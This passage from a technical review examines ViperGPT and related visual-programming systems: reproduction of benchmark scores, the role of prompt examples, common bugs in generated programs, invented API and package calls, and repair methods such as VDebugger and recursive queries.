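A system can also break a question down without writing code. In the last row of the longer table, a version of GPT-3 generates one question at a time for BLIP-2 and, after each reply, generates either another question or a final answer. In one example, the original question is whether the food a woman is preparing has been fried. GPT-3 first generates a question about what is in the image, and BLIP-2 answers that a person is preparing a salad. GPT-3 then generates a question about whether the lettuce has been fried, receives "no", and gives "no" as the final answer. A program written in advance couldn't have included the second question, because the original question doesn't mention lettuce.

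Khandelwal and colleagues compared this step-by-step method with the version of ViperGPT that has only BLIP-2. On questions with free-form answers, the step-by-step method reached 92% of ViperGPT's score on average. On multiple choice, it scored 4 points higher on A-OKVQA and 17 points higher on ScienceQA. They conclude that breaking a question down can help even without code.

Some of the step-by-step method's lead over ViperGPT on ScienceQA may come from two differences other than its use of English instead of Python, which makes the result weaker evidence against code. First, GPT-3 could use its own knowledge of science to reach the final answer in the step-by-step method, while ViperGPT's programs could no longer call GPT-3 for facts. The gap was largest in geography, where many questions depend on knowing facts, with 75% for the step-by-step method and 27% for ViperGPT. Second, the step-by-step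 method processed each reply before choosing the next question.

### Repeating the RefCOCO test

Stanic and colleagues tried to reproduce the RefCOCO score with the released code. OpenAI had discontinued Codex, so they used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write the programs, with 16 examples made for the benchmark. ViperGPT scored 60.5%, compared with the published 72.0%.

A second group, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2024), got almost the same score. *VDebugger* ran ViperGPT with five language models as a baseline for the group's debugging method. With GPT-3.5, ViperGPT scored 60.6%.

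| Benchmark | GLIP or BLIP-2 alone | ViperGPT, published | ViperGPT with five other program generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO | 55.0% | 72.0% | 54.0% to 60.6% |
| RefCOCO+ | 52.2% | 67.0% | 49.6% to 54.7% |
| GQA | 44.7% | 48.1% | 43.1% to 47.3% |

The best of the five generators comes close to the published GQA score. But on RefCOCO, the programs add at most 5.6 points to GLIP's score instead of 17, and on RefCOCO+ they add at most 2.5 instead of 14.8.

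Codex may have written better programs for this task. It is also possible that both repeat tests measured average IoU, while Surís and colleagues, whose labels are ambiguous, used a different metric. If 72.0% is the share of boxes above an IoU threshold, it could be well above the average IoU of the same boxes. Neither explanation is easy to check now that Codex is no longer available.

Stanic and colleagues also found two fallbacks in the released code. If a RefCOCO program fails to return a box, the code returns an "average" box. If a GQA program crashes, BLIP-2 answers the question. They object that such additions make it hard to tell how much the programs themselves achieve.

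The GQA fallback probably made little difference to ViperGPT's score. In tests by Khandelwal and colleagues, about 2% of GQA programs crashed. If BLIP-2 answers 45% of those questions correctly, the fallback adds about 0.9 points. The fallback is sensible in a working system, and CodeVQA has the same one. But a comparison with BLIP-2 should report how often ViperGPT fell back on BLIP-2.

### What the examples contribute

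The hand-written examples in ViperGPT's prompt have a large effect on its score, so the dispute over calling it "zero-shot" is only partly about words. When Stanic and colleagues removed the examples from the RefCOCO prompt, the score fell from 60.5% to 46.7%. GLIP alone scored 55.0%, so without examples the programs seem to have hurt accuracy more than they helped.

Some of the examples contained rules specific to the benchmark, such as the rule that a phrase about clothing refers to the person wearing it. A language model can't infer this from a list of tools, and an end-to-end model given only the phrase doesn't get the hint. A comparison between the two therefore also measures the prompt writer's work.

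The effect was even larger on NExT-QA. Given ViperGPT's specification but no examples, Google's code-bison model wrote programs that answered 11.5% of the questions correctly. Random guessing gets 20%, because each question has five options. The lower score suggests that many programs returned no usable answer.

More examples don't always help. Khandelwal and colleagues added three examples per benchmark to the version of ViperGPT that had only BLIP-2. Its scores rose by an average of about 2 points on VQAv2, GQA and OK-VQA, but fell from 57.8% to 47.2% on A-OKVQA with free-form answers. Examples seem to work best when one pattern of program suits most questions. A-OKVQA questions vary more. For example, one asks where a skier in a red jacket will probably finish in a race.

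### Answering video questions without the video

Stanic and colleagues gave code-bison the NExT-QA questions and answer options but no information about the videos. It chose the correct answer 53.3% of the time. When they added a caption for one frame per second, it reached 58.9%. Their program-writing system, with redesigned tools, reached 61.0%.

They ran these tests on the hard questions but compared the results with ViperGPT's 60.0%, its score on the full set. ViperGPT scored 49.8% on the hard temporal questions and 56.4% on the hard causal ones, so its overall score on the hard questions must lie between those figures. A language model that saw no video was thus about as accurate as ViperGPT and more accurate than the supervised model HiTeA, which scored below 49% on both types.

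This weakens the claim that ViperGPT reasons about causes and time in videos, because GPT-3, which picks the final option, could often have chosen it from the wording alone. ViperGPT may still have used the videos for many answers, but the scores don't show how many.

Many video benchmarks have the same problem. *Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 115 of them for such shortcuts, using up to 300 questions from each. On 35 benchmarks, systems given no frames came close to the accuracy of a model that had the video. When the frames were shuffled, models kept a median of 96% of their accuracy on the 51 benchmarks tested this way.

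### Counting and logic

Counting and logic should be where programs help most, since Python does both exactly. Wu and colleagues provide the most direct test. They ran ViperGPT with CodeLlama-7B, a small open model, writing the programs, and also with larger program generators. These are the scores before any debugging:

| Benchmark | BLIP-2 alone | ViperGPT, CodeLlama-7B | ViperGPT, CodeLlama-70B | ViperGPT, GPT-3.5 |
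|---|---|---|---|---|
| TallyQA, complex counting | 29.9% | 45.4% | 45.2% | 43.6% |
| NLVRv2, statements about two photographs | 55.4% | 59.7% | 68.1% | 63.9% |
| GQA, mixed questions | 44.7% | 43.1% | 46.1% | 45.9% |

The programs add about 15 points on TallyQA, even when a small model writes them. The other four generators scored between 43.6% and 47.7%. The choice of generator therefore made little difference, which suggests that the vision models limit the score. The programs also use GLIP to find the objects as well as Python to count them, so some of the gain may come from the detector rather than the code.

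The comparison on NLVRv2 is less clear because BLIP-2 accepts only one image. Wu and colleagues joined the two photographs into one picture for it, while the programs could examine each photograph separately and combine the results in Python. BLIP-2 scored 55.4%, barely better than guessing. The 70-billion-parameter generator scored 8.4 points higher than the small one, so the quality of the code mattered more here than in counting.

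On GQA, programs from CodeLlama-7B scored lower than BLIP-2 alone. Khandelwal and colleagues break the GQA results down by question type, which shows where programs help. They label these figures "failure rates", but the figures fit the overall scores only if they are accuracies.

| Type of GQA question | BLIP-2 alone | ViperGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an object is present | 72% | 80% |
| Whether an object has a property | 58% | 67% |
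| Two objects joined by "and" or "or" | 62% | 68% |
| Comparing the properties of objects | 56% | 56% |
| Open questions about relations | 42% | 39% |
| Choosing between two categories | 84% | 53% |

ViperGPT did better on questions that combine two conditions, as expected from a system that can use Python's `and` and `or`. But it gained at least as much on single yes-or-no questions, which need no logic, so a good part of the improvement must come from GLIP and X-VLM. It did not improve on questions that compare properties, such as the one about the two skiers' jackets, probably because misreading one color is enough to make the answer wrong.

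A more recent test found the same weakness in arithmetic. In *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (2026), ViperGPT did about as well as end-to-end models on two logic tasks with pictures of digits and geometric shapes, but much worse on a task that involves adding digits. On the logic tasks, its detector found all the digits or shapes. The paper examines whether the detector caused the poor addition scores, since every program begins by locating the digits.

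### How general models score now

General vision-language models have since overtaken ViperGPT's 2023 scores on these benchmarks without writing programs. *Chain-of-Glimpse* (2026) reports that the open model InternVL3-8B scores 77.3% on NExT-QA; ViperGPT scored 60.0%. *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* reports that the much smaller InternVL1.5-2B scores 63.2% on GQA; ViperGPT scored 48.1%. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the newer models may have trained on data from these benchmarks and ViperGPT had not.

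*GroundAnything* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports models' average scores for locating objects across RefCOCO, RefCOCO+ and RefCOCOg, the last of which has longer descriptions. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max averaged 80.2% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 77.8%. The GroundAnything model, which has only 4 billion parameters and specializes in locating objects, averaged 85.3%. ViperGPT's published scores were 72.0% on RefCOCO and 67.0% on RefCOCO+.

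Yu and colleagues use a stricter measure than some others, so the gap to ViperGPT is only approximate. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives the 4-billion-parameter model an average of 89.0% on the same three benchmarks, while Yu and colleagues measured 75.2%.

Programs also help less when the vision model is stronger. Wu and colleagues tested BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, a more capable model from the same family, on GQA with and without programs. Programs raised BLIP-2's score from 43.1% to 45.4%, but InstructBLIP's only from 48.3% to 48.4%. Extra steps can still help a strong model if they include checking the evidence along the way. *Chain-of-Glimpse* adds a step-by-step search for the relevant objects in a video, which raised InternVL3-8B's NExT-QA score from 77.3% to 81.3%.

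## How generated programs go wrong

A benchmark score gives the share of wrong answers but not their causes. A generated program can misuse a tool, combine valid tool calls with faulty logic, pass on a tool's mistake, or return an unusable answer. Some programs do several of these, and many of the mistakes produce no error message.

### Misusing a tool

*Self-Training Large Language Models for Improved Visual Program Synthesis With Visual Reinforcement* is a paper on training a model on its own programs, and its supplement prints a number of ViperGPT programs that failed. GPT-3.5 wrote this one, shown here with a shorter variable name, for the question "Is it outdoors?":

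```python
return photo.exist("outdoors")
```

The line contains three mistakes. The method's name is `exists`, not `exist`, so Python should stop with an `AttributeError`, although the supplement gives the output as `False`. Even with the correct name, the method would return true or false, while the GQA benchmark requires "yes" or "no". The method would also run an object detector, and "outdoors" isn't an object. A program that got the right answer used `verify_property` to check whether the scene had the property "outdoors", then converted the result to "yes".

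Generated programs can also pass the wrong arguments to functions. For a question about whether a carpet and a frame were made of the same material, GPT-3.5 wrote `carpet.verify_property("carpet", frame.category)`. The second argument should be a property such as "wooden", but `category` holds the name of an object, so the call checks whether the carpet has the property "frame".

Python doesn't enforce declared return types, so a generated program can declare one type and return another. Khandelwal and colleagues illustrate ViperGPT with a program that counts black cats and returns a number, although it declares that it returns text (`-> str`). This is harmless if the surrounding software converts the number to text before scoring. But a RefCOCO program that returns text fails because the task requires a bounding box.

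Sometimes no available tool can do what the program needs. One RefCOCO-style request was for "the longer row of meatballs". The program detected meatballs, then used `simple_query` to ask whether each patch was a longer row of meatballs. A patch containing one meatball isn't enough to answer that, because "longer" compares two rows. Working out the rows from the detection boxes would take a lot of geometry. The code returns the first match, although according to its comment it picks one at random.

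### Joining valid calls with faulty logic

Stanic and colleagues found that language models confuse left with right and top with bottom, even when they choose the right tools. Their example is a request for the second person from the right. The program looks something like this:

```python
people = photo.find("person")
people.sort(key=lambda p: p.horizontal_center)
return people[1]
```

Every call is valid and the sort is correct. But Python counts from 0, so `people[1]` is the second person from the left. The last line should be `return people[-2]`, because negative numbers count from the end.

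The effect of the mistake depends on how many people are in the photograph. With five people, the program returns the wrong one. With three, the second from the left is also the second from the right, so the answer is correct and a test on that photograph would not reveal the mistake. With only one person in the list, Python stops with an `IndexError`.

Videos cause a similar problem. Stanic and colleagues report that models sometimes mix up whether "before" means a smaller or a larger frame number.

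Other programs go wrong because a variable doesn't contain what its name suggests. For a question about the color of a man's hat, GPT-3.5 wrote a program that found the men in the picture, kept those for whom `exists("hat")` was true, and stored them as `hat_patches`. The program then queried the color of the first patch, which showed a man wearing a hat, and got "green", although the hat was brown.

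In the worst case in the supplement, the question is whether a tag and a bed have different colors. CodeLlama-7B's program never examines the bed. It looks for a red tag and, if it finds one, compares the tag's category with the word "bed". Those two words always differ, so the program answers "yes" if it finds a red tag and "no" otherwise. The paper reports similar failures from every language model tested, including models that could answer other questions of the same type.

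### Passing on a tool's mistake

A program can be reasonable and still fail because a tool returns something false. This one answers whether an animal is a squirrel or a dog:

```python
if len(photo.find("squirrel")) > 0:
    return "squirrel"
return "dog"
```

The picture showed a dog, but the detector labeled it a squirrel, so the program returned "squirrel". The program never searched for a dog, so it had no second result that could conflict with the first. ViperGPT's `best_text_match` would have suited the question better, because it compares both names with the picture and returns the better match.

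The order of the tests can also change the answer. For a question about whether a scene was a beach or a field, a program checked `exists("beach")` first and returned "beach" when the detector reported one, but the scene was a field. If the detector would also have reported a field, reversing the order would have given the right answer.

Detectors make such mistakes partly because they report an object only when their confidence passes a threshold. Raising the threshold makes a detector miss more real objects, and lowering it makes it report more false ones. Stanic and colleagues point out that no single threshold works best for every image, but someone has to choose one.

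### Ending with an unusable answer

Some programs reach their last line without having found anything to return. GPT-3.5 wrote roughly the following to decide whether the weather was partly cloudy or cloudless:

```python
cloudy = photo.exists("partly cloudy")
clear = photo.exists("cloudless")
if cloudy and not clear:
    return "partly cloudy"
if clear and not cloudy:
    return "cloudless"
return "unknown"
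```

The program returned "unknown", so the detector must have found either both options or neither. "Unknown" accurately reports a failed search, but it is certain to be marked wrong when the question offers two options. Passing the whole question to `simple_query` gave the correct answer, "partly cloudy".

Another program should have identified the animal on a gray street as a horse but returned "Animal not found on gray street." A third returned `None` when the expected answer was "yes".

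On multiple-choice questions, the GPT-3 matching step that Khandelwal and colleagues used can hide a program's failure to produce an answer, because it turns an output of "unknown" into one of the options, which may be the right one. The "average" box in ViperGPT's released code similarly hides failures on RefCOCO, because it looks like any other box in the final output.

### How errors add up

Suppose that answering the question about the two skiers' jackets takes four steps: writing a correct program, finding both skiers, and reading the color of each jacket. If each step is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that all four are right is

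0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66

An end-to-end model that answers 70% of such questions correctly would be right more often than the program gets all four steps right. For all four steps to be right 70% of the time, each would have to be right about 91.5% of the time. Splitting a question into steps therefore raises the chance of getting everything right only if the steps are considerably easier than the question.

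Errors often aren't independent. A dark or blurry photograph makes it harder both to find the skiers and to read the colors, so those errors tend to occur together. If all four steps always failed on the same questions, they would all be right on 90% of questions. If no two steps ever failed on the same question, 4 × 10% = 40% of questions would contain an error and 60% would not. The true figure must lie between 60% and 90%, however the errors are related.

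Multiplying the 90% rates also gives the exact chance that every step is right when the steps aren't independent, if each rate is the step's success rate when all earlier steps were right. But developers usually publish a model's accuracy on ordinary benchmark images. A model that reads colors well in whole photographs may do worse on the small crops that programs often give it.

The 66% is the chance that every step is right, but the answer can be right even when a step is wrong. If both jackets are navy and the vision model calls both black, the program still correctly returns "yes". Counting one muffin twice was also harmless in the muffin example. If a yes-or-no program were right half the time when a step failed, it would answer 66% + 34%/2 = 83% of the questions correctly.

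A loop can make a program much more accurate on some images than on others. Suppose a program checks ten skiers to answer whether all of them are wearing helmets, and each check is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. If all ten are wearing helmets, a single mistake makes the program answer "no", so it is right only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the time. If three of them are not, the program wrongly answers "yes" only if it misses all three and makes no mistake about the others, which happens in about one in 2,000 such photographs. The program and the vision model are the same in both cases, so a single accuracy figure for either is a poor guide to how likely a particular answer is to be right.

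### Shares of samples and shares of errors

Researchers have measured how often the programs themselves are at fault, but they divide by different totals:

| Study | What it counted | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and Kembhavi | Incorrect VisProg programs on GQA | All inspected samples | 16% |
| Wu and colleagues | Errors due to program logic in ViperGPT | All errors | 58% |
| Khandelwal and colleagues | ViperGPT programs that Python stopped during the run | All programs | 1% to 18% |
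| Stanic and colleagues | RefCOCO programs that failed to produce a box | All samples | 12.8% |

Gupta and Kembhavi read the step records of about 100 samples per task. Incorrect programs were the largest source of error on GQA. With so few samples, the true share of questions affected could plausibly be from about 10% to 24%. On the other tasks, the tools caused more errors than the programs did. They estimate that a better question-answering model could improve the NLVRv2 results by up to 24%. The main source of error in tagging was `List`, which gets facts from GPT-3, and in image editing it was `Select`, which picks the region that matches a description.

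The 58% comes from a preliminary evaluation by Wu and colleagues. They examined 100 examples each from GQA, NLVRv2 and RefCOCOg. Program errors made up 49% to 62% of all errors, depending on the dataset, and vision model errors made up the rest. They separately counted answers that were correct but differed from the official ones.

The gap between VisProg's 16% and ViperGPT's 58% is smaller than it looks, because the first is a share of all inspected samples and the second is a share of errors. VisProg answered about half of its GQA questions correctly. If that was also true of the inspected samples, incorrect programs would account for roughly a third of its errors. If ViperGPT got half of its questions wrong, 58% of its errors would be 29% of all samples. ViperGPT's rate would still be nearly twice VisProg's, but the studies used different datasets and language models, and different people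 judged the causes of the errors.

Deciding what caused an error is also partly a matter of judgment. The program that returned "squirrel" failed because of the detector, but a more careful program would also have tested for a dog. The weather program used the detector for something that isn't an object and returned an answer that wasn't one of the options.

These figures are from 2022 to 2024, and program errors depend heavily on the language model. For example, faulty programs were rare in the 2025 runs of VisProg with DeepSeek-V3.

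### What a successful run proves

Khandelwal and colleagues recorded how many of ViperGPT's programs crashed on each benchmark. In the table, syntax errors are errors that keep Python from starting the program. The last column gives the same system's accuracy, with a language model grading the free-form answers.

| Benchmark | Syntax errors | Run-time errors | Finished | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
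| VQAv2 | 0% | 1% | 99% | 63.9% |
| GQA | 0% | 2% | 98% | 52.6% |
| OK-VQA | 0% | 1% | 99% | 57.1% |
| A-OKVQA | 0% | 4% | 96% | 61.7% |
| A-OKVQA, multiple choice | 1% | 12% | 86% | 52.9% |
| ScienceQA, multiple choice | 3% | 18% | 79% | 36.0% |

On GQA, 98% of the programs finished, but only 52.6% of the answers were correct. If crashed programs got no credit, about 54% of the finished ones were right, and that is the highest the figure could be. Knowing that a program ran without an error should therefore raise one's confidence in its answer by only about one percentage point.

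A crash is more informative, and crashes were far more common on the multiple-choice benchmarks. Khandelwal and colleagues consider ScienceQA in particular unlike the tasks ViperGPT was designed for. The types of run-time error also differed between benchmarks. Only 2% of GQA programs crashed at run time, and 42% of those crashes were `AttributeError`s, which occur when a program uses a method or property that an object doesn't have. On multiple-choice A-OKVQA, 61% of run-time errors were `NameError`s, which come from using an undefined variable or function.

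The type of error shows where Python stopped, which isn't always where the mistake was. An `IndexError` may mean that the program used the wrong list index, or that the detector missed an object and left the list too short.

Stanic and colleagues found a much higher failure rate on RefCOCO, 12.8%, when Google's code-bison wrote programs for ViperGPT's tools. They counted a program as failed if the detector found nothing to return, the output had the wrong type, or another error occurred, such as a call to a nonexistent function. A RefCOCO program has to return a box, so a failed detection is easy to notice. A GQA program might return "no" after the same failed detection and be counted as a success.

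Python raises an error only when it can't carry out an instruction. It has no information about the question, so it raises no error when a program counts from the wrong end to find the second person, or when a tool confuses a dog with a squirrel. Python also looks up a method only when it reaches the line that uses it, so a program with an invented method in its "no skiers found" branch will run without an error on every photograph in which the detector finds a skier. A faulty program can also give the right answer by luck, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the program is sound.

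### Invented and misused functions outside vision

ViperGPT's prompt lists about a dozen functions. No prompt could fully describe the hundreds of thousands of libraries used in general programming, so a language model writing general code has to rely much more on what it learned in training.

*Gorilla* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested language models on 1,645 calls that load machine-learning models from three public collections. When asked for code that uses Torch Hub to turn recorded speech into text, GPT-4 named a model that doesn't exist, and Anthropic's Claude chose the wrong library. Patil and colleagues count an invented model as a hallucination and the incorrect use of a real call as an error. To tell them apart, they parsed each answer and searched their database for a matching call.

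These are GPT-4's results on the two collections for which they checked the complete call:

| Documentation in the prompt | Correct | Invented call | Real call, wrongly used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torch Hub: none | 38.7% | 36.6% | 24.7% |
| Torch Hub: found by keyword search | 35.5% | 11.3% | 53.2% |
| Torch Hub: the correct entry | 66.1% | 0.5% | 33.3% |
| TensorFlow Hub: none | 18.2% | 78.7% | 3.1% |
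| TensorFlow Hub: found by keyword search | 34.0% | 37.1% | 28.9% |
| TensorFlow Hub: the correct entry | 55.9% | 38.0% | 6.1% |

Documentation greatly reduced invented calls, but only the correct documentation reliably helped. On Torch Hub, the keyword search often returned the wrong entry, and GPT-4 then used a real call that was wrong for the request. Its accuracy was slightly lower than without any documentation.

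Even with the correct documentation entry, GPT-4 got a third of its Torch Hub calls wrong. GPT-3.5, Claude and Gorilla, a small model that Patil and colleagues trained for this task, had error rates between 32% and 33%. Such similar rates suggest a problem with the test questions or the documentation rather than with the models. Gorilla invented 7% of its Torch Hub calls when it had no documentation and none when it had the correct entry.

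Models are much more likely to invent calls to an unfamiliar library. *Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs* (2025) tested four small models on 200 pieces of code from a Huawei project. On average, the models invented 12.75% of their calls to public libraries and 85.25% of their calls to the project's internal functions. ViperGPT's `ImagePatch` was also new to Codex, which is a good reason to put its whole specification in the prompt.

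A model's mistake is harder to notice when it calls a real but unsuitable function than when it invents one. *Identifying and Mitigating API Misuse in Large Language Models* (Zhuo, He and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the code should find the point farthest from a reference point, so it needs the length of a vector. The model used `np.abs`, which removes the minus sign from each number separately. For the vector (3, −4), the length is 5, but `np.abs` returns (3, 4). The call runs without an error because the function exists and the input is valid.

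Zhuo and colleagues removed method names and arguments from real Python and Java code and had three models fill them in. The 2024 version of GitHub Copilot restored the original method name in 63.7% of the Python cases. In a sample of the other Python cases, 33% of its methods were invented, 25% were real but wrong for the purpose, and 27% were acceptable alternatives. Copilot therefore invented the method in about 12% of all Python cases, and by the same calculation the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B did so in about 4%. With Python arguments, Copilot's most common mistake was to leave out one that the function needed.

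In *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, on three sets of Python tasks. They report that between 8.1% and 40% of responses used library features that don't exist. These figures may be somewhat too high because they are based on four types of Python error, including `TypeError` and `AttributeError`, which can also occur when a program applies a real method to an unexpected value, such as `None`.

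The most recent large study of how often models invent packages, the downloadable bundles that contain libraries, is Churilov's *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026). It collected nearly 200,000 responses to Python and JavaScript questions from five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Depending on the model, between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages mentioned didn't exist. GPT-4 Turbo, the best 2024 model in an earlier study, invented 3.6%, so the best rate has hardly changed. Open models averaged 21.7% in 2024, but the one open model among the five, DeepSeek V3.2, did about as well as the others. Churilov ran the two Claude models without extended reasoning and GPT-5.4-mini with minimal reasoning, so they might do better at other settings.

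An invented package normally causes an error when someone tries to install it. But anyone can register an unused name. If an attacker does so, the installation succeeds without that error and can put harmful code on the computers of people who follow the model's suggestion. All five models had 104 invented names in common. About 1% of the invented names came into use within six months, and someone registered one of them with malware after Churilov's tests.

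In stronger models, misunderstanding a real function may be a bigger problem than inventing one. *Toward Interactive Understanding of Code APIs* (2026) had models work out what an unfamiliar function does by trying inputs and looking at the results. Only 0.7% of the failures of the three strongest models, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, were hallucinations, defined here as reasoning that contradicted results the model had already seen. More often, the models tried too narrow a range of inputs and settled on a description that was only partly right. They tended to choose inputs that would confirm their current guess, so they missed behavior that other inputs would have revealed.

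## Repairing programs with better interfaces, debuggers and tests

A program that counts from the wrong end of a list runs without an error, so Python's error messages won't reveal the mistake. Between 2023 and 2025, researchers tried several ways to prevent or catch such mistakes. Some gave the language model functions that are harder to misuse. Others had a second model examine a record of the run, or tested each program on extra pictures before trusting it.

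### Functions for space and time

To prevent mix-ups of left and right or of earlier and later, Stanic and colleagues added functions to ViperGPT's API specification that take over some of the reasoning about space and time. For images, `sort_patches_left_to_right` puts objects in order, and similar functions sort them from bottom to top or front to back. Others return the middle object, the object closest to another one, or the area on one side of an object. With these functions, a program for "the second person from the right" could be:

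```python
people = photo.find("person")
people = sort_patches_left_to_right(people)
return people[-2]
```

The function's name makes the order of the list clear, but the language model still has to count from the correct end. If it writes `people[1]`, the program returns the second person from the left, as before. The specification includes an example that picks the second object from the top with `[-2]`, and that example may help as much as the function does.

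The video functions do more for the program, and a single call can handle most of a question. `get_video_segment_after_event` returns the part of a video that follows an event, so the program doesn't have to do arithmetic on frame numbers. Two related functions return the part before the event and the event itself. `caption_video` describes a video, and a video version of `simple_query` answers a question about it.

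### Examples from 16 labeled cases

Instead of writing in-context examples by hand, Stanic and colleagues start with 16 labeled cases, each with an image or video, a question and the right answer. The language model writes programs for these cases without seeing any examples. The system runs the programs, keeps the ones that score best, and uses them as examples in the prompt for later questions. People only have to supply the answers, which takes much less skill than writing programs. When the tools or the language model change, the system can generate new examples from the same 16 cases.

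This works only if the language model can solve some of the cases unaided. Google's code-bison solved only three of the 16 NExT-QA cases with ViperGPT's original functions, so the prompt could contain only three correct examples. The method also keeps any program that gives the right answer, even one that is right by luck.

Stanic and colleagues chose the 16 cases by hand to cover different types of question. With the original functions, these cases raised the average IoU on RefCOCO from 41.7% to 46.9%, while 16 random cases left it at 41.5%. Starting from 100 random cases and keeping the 16 best programs gave 47.9%, so more labels can replace careful selection.

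### New attempts and a lower threshold

When a program fails to run, the system can show the language model its code and the error message and ask for a correction. Stanic and colleagues found that this didn't help, but that repeating the original prompt to sample a new program did, and scores kept rising over several attempts. They suggest that seeing the old code may lead a model to write the same solution again, especially a model not trained for conversation.

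When the code is fine but the detector finds nothing, the system lowers the detector's confidence threshold and runs the program again. The threshold starts at 0.15, stricter than the default of 0.1, so early attempts produce fewer false detections. With a fixed threshold, RefCOCO scores were 48.2% at 0.1, 47.1% at 0.15 and 33.7% at 0.2. Lowering the threshold only after failures gave 51.2%.

This suits RefCOCO because every phrase describes something in the picture, so an empty result has to be wrong. For the question "Is there a dog?", an empty result may be correct, and lowering the threshold until the detector reports a dog would then produce a wrong answer.

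### What each change added

The next table adds the changes one at a time, with code-bison writing the programs.

| System | RefCOCO | RefCOCO+ | GQA | NExT-QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViperGPT's functions, no examples | 38.4% | 32.0% | 27.9% | 11.5% |
| With the new functions | 42.3% | 34.0% | 30.0% | 57.6% |
| With automatic examples as well | 47.3% | 41.7% | 30.6% | 60.7% |
| With new attempts as well | 48.2% | 42.9% | 32.4% | 61.0% |
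| With a falling threshold as well | 51.2% | 45.7% | 33.4% | – |

The automatic examples and the falling threshold also reduced the share of RefCOCO programs that failed to produce a box, from 12.8% to 4.8% with ViperGPT's functions and from 9.1% to 3.8% with the new functions. Some of the additional boxes were around the wrong object, but the share of accurate boxes rose too.

Most of the jump on NExT-QA from 11.5% to 57.6% probably came from programs that now returned a usable answer, rather than from better reasoning about time. The first score was worse than guessing, and code-bison had reached 58.9% from captions of the frames, without writing a program. A program that calls `caption_video` and then selects an answer does nearly the same thing. The full system scored 2.1 points higher than code-bison did with captions.

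On GQA, the full system scored 33.4%, well below the 40.1% that its own vision model, PaLI-3, scored by answering the questions directly. One possible reason is that the specification printed for RefCOCO and GQA has no function for asking PaLI-3 a question. If the GQA programs lacked such a function, they had to derive every answer from detections and property checks.

The results on RefCOCO are better. The detector alone, OWLv2, scored 33.5% when given the whole phrase, and the full system added 17.7 points. On RefCOCO+ it added 14. Surís and colleagues reported similar gains for ViperGPT over its own detector, GLIP, but Stanic and colleagues achieved theirs without hand-written programs. Their final RefCOCO score is still below the 55.0% that GLIP scored alone, though GLIP was much better at this task than OWLv2.

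### Programs that call for further programs

A single long program has to get every detail right at once. Ge, Subramanian and colleagues (2023), in *Recursive Visual Programming*, let the language model postpone some of the details. They add one function to ViperGPT, `recursive_query`, which takes a smaller question about an image. When a running program reaches such a call, the language model writes a new program for the smaller question, Python runs it, and the result goes back to the original program. For a question about whether a picture shows both a black skateboard and a motorcycle, the original program could be:

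```python
skateboard = photo.recursive_query("Return a bool: is there a black skateboard?")
motorcycle = photo.recursive_query("Return a bool: is there a motorcycle?")
return bool_to_yesno(skateboard and motorcycle)
```

The new programs can also call `recursive_query`, up to a depth of ten. If a program just passes on the question it received, the system stops recursing and uses `simple_query`.

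The words "Return a bool" specify that the result should be true or false. Without them, the new program might return the text "no". Python treats any text that isn't empty as true, so the original program would count "no" as a yes. Ge and colleagues measured the effect on the questions for which the language model, GPT-3.5, chose to use the function:

| Type of result | GQA | COVR |
|---|---|---|
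| No recursion | 56.0% | 60.7% |
| Recursion, type not specified | 55.3% | 53.6% |
| Recursion, always text | 65.0% | 60.1% |
| Recursion, type specified in the question | 70.2% | 67.9% |

There were only 309 such questions in the GQA test set. On the full benchmarks, recursion raised ViperGPT's score from 44.6% to 45.6% on GQA and from 51.7% to 52.7% on COVR. The largest gain, from 61.6% to 66.1%, was on one version of a test about spatial relations. Ge and colleagues point out that most benchmark questions are too short to need recursion. When the system does use recursion, it takes about twice as long and costs about three times as much.

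Recursion doesn't remove the mistakes discussed in the previous section. In a sample of 50 wrong answers from recursive programs, 22% came from faulty logic within one of the smaller programs, 18% from the way the programs fit together, and 52% from the vision models.

Shorter programs may be easier to debug, though there is little evidence for this. Ge and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 faulty recursive programs and faulty ordinary ones for ten questions and asked it to find the bugs. It found the bug in seven of the recursive programs and two of the ordinary ones. When they told it what the bug was, it fixed seven of each kind.

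### VDebugger's trace, critic and refiner

VDebugger, a system by Wu and colleagues, separates finding a bug from fixing it. It runs a ViperGPT program and records a trace of each line as Python executes it, any variables that change, any error and the returned value. One model, the critic, uses the trace to judge whether the program is right and to locate any mistake. Another, the refiner, rewrites the faulty part. Both are versions of CodeLlama with extra training, and neither receives the picture.

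In one of their examples, the question is "What item of furniture is not large?" The trace shows roughly this:

| Line of the program | What the trace records |
|---|---|
| `image_patch = ImagePatch(image)` | `image_patch` is a patch of 500 by 375 pixels |
| `image_patch = best_image_match(..., return_index=True)` | `image_patch` changes to 0 |
| `return image_patch.simple_query(...)` | `AttributeError`: a whole number has no `simple_query` |

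The setting `return_index=True` makes the function return a position in a list instead of a patch. Python's error message refers only to the last line, but the trace shows that the line before it set `image_patch` to a number.

A trace can also reveal a mistake that causes no error. For the question about whether the skiers' jackets are the same color, a program stored two different colors in a list and then returned "yes". The critic could detect this contradiction without the photograph.

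If P is the program, the critic C calculates

score, location = C(P, trace)

The score is the critic's estimated probability that the program is correct. If it is above 0.5, the system accepts the program. Otherwise the critic copies out the program with markers around the faulty part, which can range from a word to several lines. The refiner replaces only that part. The system then runs the new program and gives the critic a new trace, for up to three rounds.

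### Making mistakes to learn from

To train the two models, Wu and colleagues needed pairs of programs that differ in one place, with one right and the other wrong. They generated these automatically in three steps:

1. CodeLlama writes programs for training questions with known answers, and the researchers keep those that answer correctly.
2. They hide a random part of each program and have CodeLlama fill the gap.
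3. They run the changed program and keep it if its answer is now wrong.

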